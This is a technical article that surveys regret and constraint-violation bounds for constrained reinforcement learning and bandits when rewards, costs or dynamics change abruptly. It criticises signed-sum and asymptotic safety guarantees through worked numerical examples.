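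To handle change, the algorithm discards its old data every W episodes and resets the policy to choosing all actions with equal probability every L episodes, but it keeps the multiplier. This schedule is fixed because the algorithm is not told when a switch will happen. For a task with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, run for 10,000 episodes with B_Δ = B_π = 10 (roughly one switch), the formulas for small tasks give W ≈ 3,420 and L ≈ 63. Data from before the switch can therefore influence the estimates for more than 3,000 episodes, and the policy returns to random actions about 160 times during the run. On a physical robot, each of those resets could cause more violations.

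### What the agent has to know

The algorithm needs the variation budget, or an upper bound on it, before the run starts. It also needs one of two pieces of information about the constraint.

The first option is strict feasibility: in every episode some policy has a cost at least γ below the limit, and the agent knows γ (not the discount factor here). It doesn't have to know the policy. This margin limits how large the correct multiplier λ* can be. At λ*, the Lagrangian value of any policy is at most the best reward within the limit, which is at most H. The policy with the margin has a Lagrangian value of at least λ*γ, even if it earns no reward. Therefore λ*γ ≤ H, and

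λ* ≤ H/γ.

Ding and Lavaei set the cap on λ at twice this value. The cap also limits windup, though not by much if γ is small. With H = 1,000 and γ = 5, the cap is 400.

The second option drops the margin but requires knowing how much costs and dynamics change between restarts. Ding and Lavaei suggest it for energy systems and supply chains, where demand forecasts are often available. It also suits a switch that affects only the reward, such as a moving target in a maze, because the changes in costs and dynamics are then zero.

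### The bounds, factor by factor

The bounds in the table hold with high probability and omit constant and logarithmic factors. S and A are the numbers of states and actions. In the "linear" setting, rewards, costs and transition probabilities are weighted sums of n known features, which allows for infinitely many states.

| Setting | Known about the constraint | Dynamic regret | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
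| Finite | Changes between restarts | S^(2/3) A^(1/3) H^(5/3) M^((1+ρ)/2) B^(1/3) | S^(2/3) A^(1/3) H^(5/3) M^((2−ρ)/2) B^(1/3) |
| Finite | Margin γ | (1/γ) S^(2/3) A^(1/3) H^(5/2) M^(2/3) B^(1/3) | Same as regret |
| Linear | Changes between restarts | n^(9/8) H^(5/2) M^(3/4) (√n B_Δ + B_π)^(1/3) | Same as regret |
| Linear | Margin γ | (1/γ) times the row above | Same as regret |

In the finite setting, B = B_Δ + B_π, and the designer picks ρ between 1/3 and 1/2. At ρ = 1/2, total regret and total violation both grow as M^(3/4). Lowering ρ to 1/3 slows the growth of regret to M^(2/3) but speeds up the growth of violation to M^(5/6).

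All these bounds are sublinear, meaning that they grow more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average per episode tends to zero, though slowly. With M^(3/4), halving the average takes sixteen times as many episodes. The bound grows with the cube root of the amount of change, so eight times as much change only doubles it. Halving the margin γ also doubles it. Doubling the episode length H multiplies the bounds with H^(5/2) by 5.7, and by more if the longer episodes also increase the budget.

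The theorem limits how fast violations can grow with the number of episodes, but for realistic run lengths the bound is too large to be useful. In the example with 10 states, γ = 1 and the hidden factors set to 1, the violation bound for 10,000 episodes is about 2.9 million. Even an agent that incurred the maximum cost on every step could not exceed 100,000 over those episodes. This maximum grows in proportion to the number of episodes, and the bound falls below it only after about 250 million episodes.

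### A thousand units, spent all at once

Even if all the factors except M^(3/4) are 1, the bound allows a total violation of 1,000 over 10,000 episodes. An agent that exceeds its limit by 10 in each of the 100 episodes after a single switch, and never again, reaches exactly that total and satisfies the bound. So does an agent that exceeds the limit by 0.1 in every episode.

A longer run allows more violation during the transition. With a million episodes, the same formula permits 31,623 units of violation, enough for 3,162 episodes at 10 units above the limit. The average violation per episode falls from 0.1 to 0.03, even though the burst after the switch may last thirty times as long.

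The bound actually allows even more violation, because Ding and Lavaei use a signed sum, in which episodes below the limit offset episodes above it. If the agent stays 1 unit below its limit in 9,000 episodes and goes 10 units above it in the other 1,000, the signed sum is 10,000 − 9,000 = 1,000. The violations alone total 10,000, ten times what the bound seems to allow.

Ding and Lavaei defend the signed sum for systems that must balance supply and demand over time. They add that an agent that doesn't know the new cost function in advance may be unable to meet the limit in every episode. The second point is right and gives a reason to expect some violation after a switch, but it doesn't show that later caution makes up for that violation.

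### "Zero violation" without a model

*Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs* (Wei, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) seems to offer a much stronger guarantee of zero constraint violation in a changing CMDP. Its algorithm is model-free, so it updates tables of Q_R and Q_C directly, without estimating transition probabilities. It divides the run into frames of M^0.6 / B^(2/3) episodes, and at the end of each frame it resets the tables and updates the multiplier. With M = 10,000 and B = 10, a frame lasts about 54 episodes. If a switch happens early in a frame, the multiplier therefore stays the same for about fifty more episodes.

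The zero refers to the expected signed sum. The algorithm aims for a limit that is stricter than the real one by an amount proportional to M^(−0.2). Over the whole run this builds up a surplus proportional to M^0.8, and the proof ends with an inequality of the form

violation ≤ a · M^0.6 − b · M^0.8,

where a and b depend on the task. The first term bounds the excess that the multiplier has not yet worked off by the end, and for large M the surplus outweighs it. Safe episodes have then paid for the unsafe ones. Nothing in the theorem limits how high the cost rises just after a switch.

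"Large M" is also very large. For 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and a margin of 1, the condition in the theorem requires more than 10²⁵ episodes, even with its logarithmic factor set to 1. The price in reward is a dynamic regret of order

H⁴ S^(1/2) A^(1/2) B^(1/3) M^(4/5).

A more practical version of the algorithm doesn't need to know the variation budget B. It splits the run into longer epochs and tries a different guess of B in each. A second learning algorithm chooses each guess based on how well earlier ones did. A guess that broke the constraint during its epoch gets almost no credit for the reward it earned, so the agent gradually stops using it. But the agent has to try bad guesses to learn that they are bad, and the regret rises to M^(8/9). The signed violation is again zero only for enormous M. Wei and colleagues tested their algorithm with a known budget in a simulated grid world.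 It met the constraint while the environment varied, but an algorithm for changing tasks without constraints and one for constrained tasks without change did not.

### Why the amount of change has to appear

Could a better algorithm do without any limit on change? Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009), in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, proved that in general it could not, a result that also appears in an earlier conference paper by Mannor and Tsitsiklis, *Online Learning with Constraints*. Their proof uses a small game. In each round the agent chooses a risky or a cautious action while the environment, unseen, is mild or harsh:

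| | Mild | Harsh |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | Reward 1, penalty −1 | Reward 1, penalty 1 |
| Cautious | Reward 0, penalty −1 | Reward −1, penalty −1 |

The average penalty must not stay above zero. The benchmark is the best fixed mix of actions, chosen with hindsight, that would have met this constraint on average. If exactly half of the rounds were harsh, the best mix is to take the risky action every time, which gives a reward of 1 and an average penalty of 0.

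An adversary can stop the agent from matching the benchmark. The environment stays harsh while the agent's share of risky actions over all rounds so far is above three quarters. Once the share falls to three quarters, the environment turns mild for as many rounds as the harsh phase lasted, and then the cycle repeats. If the agent never lets the share fall that far, the harsh phase never ends and its average penalty stays at 0.5 or more. If it does, half of all rounds have been harsh by the end of the mild phase, and the benchmark is 1. The agent has by then taken the risky action in at most 7/8 of the rounds, so its average reward is at most 7/8. During the harsh phase, the agent cannot predict whether milder rounds will make up for the penalties.

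An agent can still be safe under this result, since always choosing the cautious action never breaks the constraint. But it can't be safe and also earn a reward that approaches this particular benchmark. The benchmark itself exceeds the limit in every harsh round and makes up for it in the mild ones, which makes it an odd standard for a safe agent. *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, a 2025 paper, describes how later researchers turned to a weaker benchmark that has to meet the constraint in every round. Ding and Lavaei's best policies also meet the limit in each episode.

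### Counting only the excess

Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints*, keep the hindsight benchmark and escape the impossibility by letting their bounds grow with the amount of change. They also sum only positive violations. With high probability, that sum is at most of order

H S √(A M log M) + S A C log M,

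or roughly √M + C. C stands for "corruption". To calculate it, one picks the single fixed set of average rewards and costs that fits the run best, then adds up how far each episode's true averages are from it, separately for rewards and for costs. The larger total is C.

The algorithm keeps a margin of uncertainty around each action's measured cost. The margin shrinks as the agent tries the action more often and grows with C. The algorithm picks the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those that would be safe if every cost were at the low end of its margin. Overestimating C lets more unsafe policies pass this test and worsens the violation bound, while underestimating it leaves the bound intact but can exclude good policies. For an unknown C, a second procedure runs several copies of the algorithm with the guesses 2, 4, 8 and so on, and learns which to follow. It reaches the same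 order of violation, provided that some policy meets the average constraint with room to spare.

For a permanent switch, however, C is an unfortunate measure. Suppose that in a run of 10,000 episodes one action's cost, at one step of the episode, changes by 1:

| What happens | Cost part of the variation budget | Corruption C | √M + C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher for 100 episodes, then back to normal | 2 | 100 | 200 |
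| Permanently higher from halfway | 1 | 5,000 | 5,100 |
| Alternates every 100 episodes | 99 | 5,000 | 5,100 |

Corruption, C, measures the time spent away from a single norm, unlike the variation budget, which counts changes. A brief hazard adds little to either measure. After a permanent switch halfway through a run, no fixed norm fits both halves, so C grows in proportion to the length of the run and the positive-violation bound is no longer sublinear. Stradi and colleagues also assume that the transition probabilities stay the same, which excludes changes such as lost legs and weak brakes.

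If someone announces the switch, the agent can avoid both problems by discarding everything and restarting the algorithm. C is then zero in each half, and the new dynamics count as a new task. Again leaving out the other factors, the two halves contribute about √5,000 each, or 141 in total, compared with 100 for a run without a switch. This guarantee is much better than the 5,100 in the table, but it requires knowing when to restart.

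A change in reward alone also inflates C, even though the constraint stays the same. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues, 2026) removes this flaw for multi-armed bandits, which are decision problems without states in which the agent picks one of several actions each round. Its C counts only changes in the constraints. Rewards can switch any number of times, and the positive violation is still of order √M + C, without the agent knowing C. If the agent sees only the results of the action it chose, regret is higher, of order √M + C√M. The result does not carry over directly to a robot arm with a new task, because a new goal endangers a robot mainly by leading it into unfamiliar states, and bandits have no states.

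### A bandit that isn't told the rate of change

*Bandits in Flux* (Si Salem, 2026) also studies bandits whose rewards and constraints both change, and compares the agent with the best safe choice in each round. In the first version of the algorithm, the designer tunes the learning rate to how much the losses or the best choices vary over the run. The second version doesn't require knowing this variation, because it runs copies with different settings and learns which to follow. Without that knowledge, its regret grows faster, as M^(7/9) instead of M^(2/3). The violation is of order √M in both versions, however much the environment changes.

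This is because, as with the integral rule in Lagrangian methods, the total signed excess during a run that starts from λ = 0 is at most the final multiplier divided by the step size α.

Si Salem proves that the multiplier stays below a constant and sets α proportional to 1/√M, which gives a bound on the summed violation that grows as √M. The proof assumes that one fixed mix of actions is safe by a margin in every round. A robot that can always stand still has such an option. The example with actions A and B may have no such mix, because the switch makes the formerly safer action the dangerous one. Even when the assumption holds, the bound limits only the signed total, in which safe rounds can offset violations.

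In the experiment, the agent had 25 actions, and their losses and constraint values abruptly shifted by five actions six times. Si Salem's algorithm had lower losses and violation than a method that restarts at regular intervals. But a grid search chose the best settings for both algorithms on this same sequence of changes, so the experiment doesn't show how well the agent does without tuning.

### Bounds on bursts and on single rounds

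To rule out the 100 bad episodes after a switch, a theorem has to restrict when violations happen or how large they are. One way is to square each excess before summing, as *Online convex optimization for cumulative constraints* (Yuan and Lamperski, 2018) does. If the squares can total at most 1,000, no episode can be more than 32 above the limit, and at most ten can be 10 above it. The bound limits small, persistent violations much less, since 10,000 episodes at 0.1 above the limit add only 100 to the total. The paper assumes a fixed constraint and studies online convex optimisation, in which the agent picks a point in each round and the losses and constraints are bowl-shaped functions. This setting is much simpler than a CMDP.

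Another way is to bound every interval of consecutive rounds. *Dynamic Regret Bounds for Online Omniprediction with Long Term Constraints* (2025) uses this idea for reward. A learner with low regret on every interval also has low dynamic regret, because one can split the run wherever the benchmark changes and add up the regret on each piece. For violations, the paper bounds the total over the run, at order √M or M^(2/3) depending on whether the benchmark keeps a margin. An interval bound on positive violations would be far more informative about a switch. If positive violations over any n consecutive episodes totaled at most √n, the first 100 episodes after the switch could add at most 10 units, however long the run.

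Stronger results exist for constraints that change gradually. *Structure-Dependent Regret and Constraint Violation Bounds for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) shows that if the constraint moves by at most δ per round, the total violation over M rounds is of order √(Mδ) + Mδ. For 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.0001, this expression equals 2. But δ is the largest change in any round, so a single jump of size 1 in an otherwise constant run raises it to 10,100.

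*Safety in the Face of Adversity* (Hamoud, Usmanova and Levy, 2025) guarantees no violation in any round, under the same condition. It assumes that the agent knows a safe starting point, that in every round some choice is safe by a fixed margin, and that the agent sees the whole loss and constraint functions after each round. The agent chooses a point that would have met the previous round's constraint with a reserve of δ. Since the constraint can have moved by at most δ, the point is still safe. To maintain this reserve, the multiplier falls in small steps when the last point was well inside the limit, and when the point was too close to the limit, it rises in a single step large enough to restore the whole reserve. Ordinary Lagrangian agents use one step size for both directions.

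Hamoud and colleagues also describe two related guarantees by other researchers. One limits the violation in round t to the order of 1/√t if the constraint changes by no more than the order of 1/t. The other rules out violations if safe choices always stay safe, which covers a switch that only relaxes the constraint.

An abrupt switch towards danger breaks all these conditions, and Hamoud and colleagues acknowledge that a large sudden change may make safety impossible to guarantee. In the stale critic example from the beginning, the switch raised an episode's cost from 2 to 20, with a limit of 10. To stay within the limit after a jump of 18, the agent would have needed a policy with a cost of −8 beforehand, which is impossible because costs cannot be negative.
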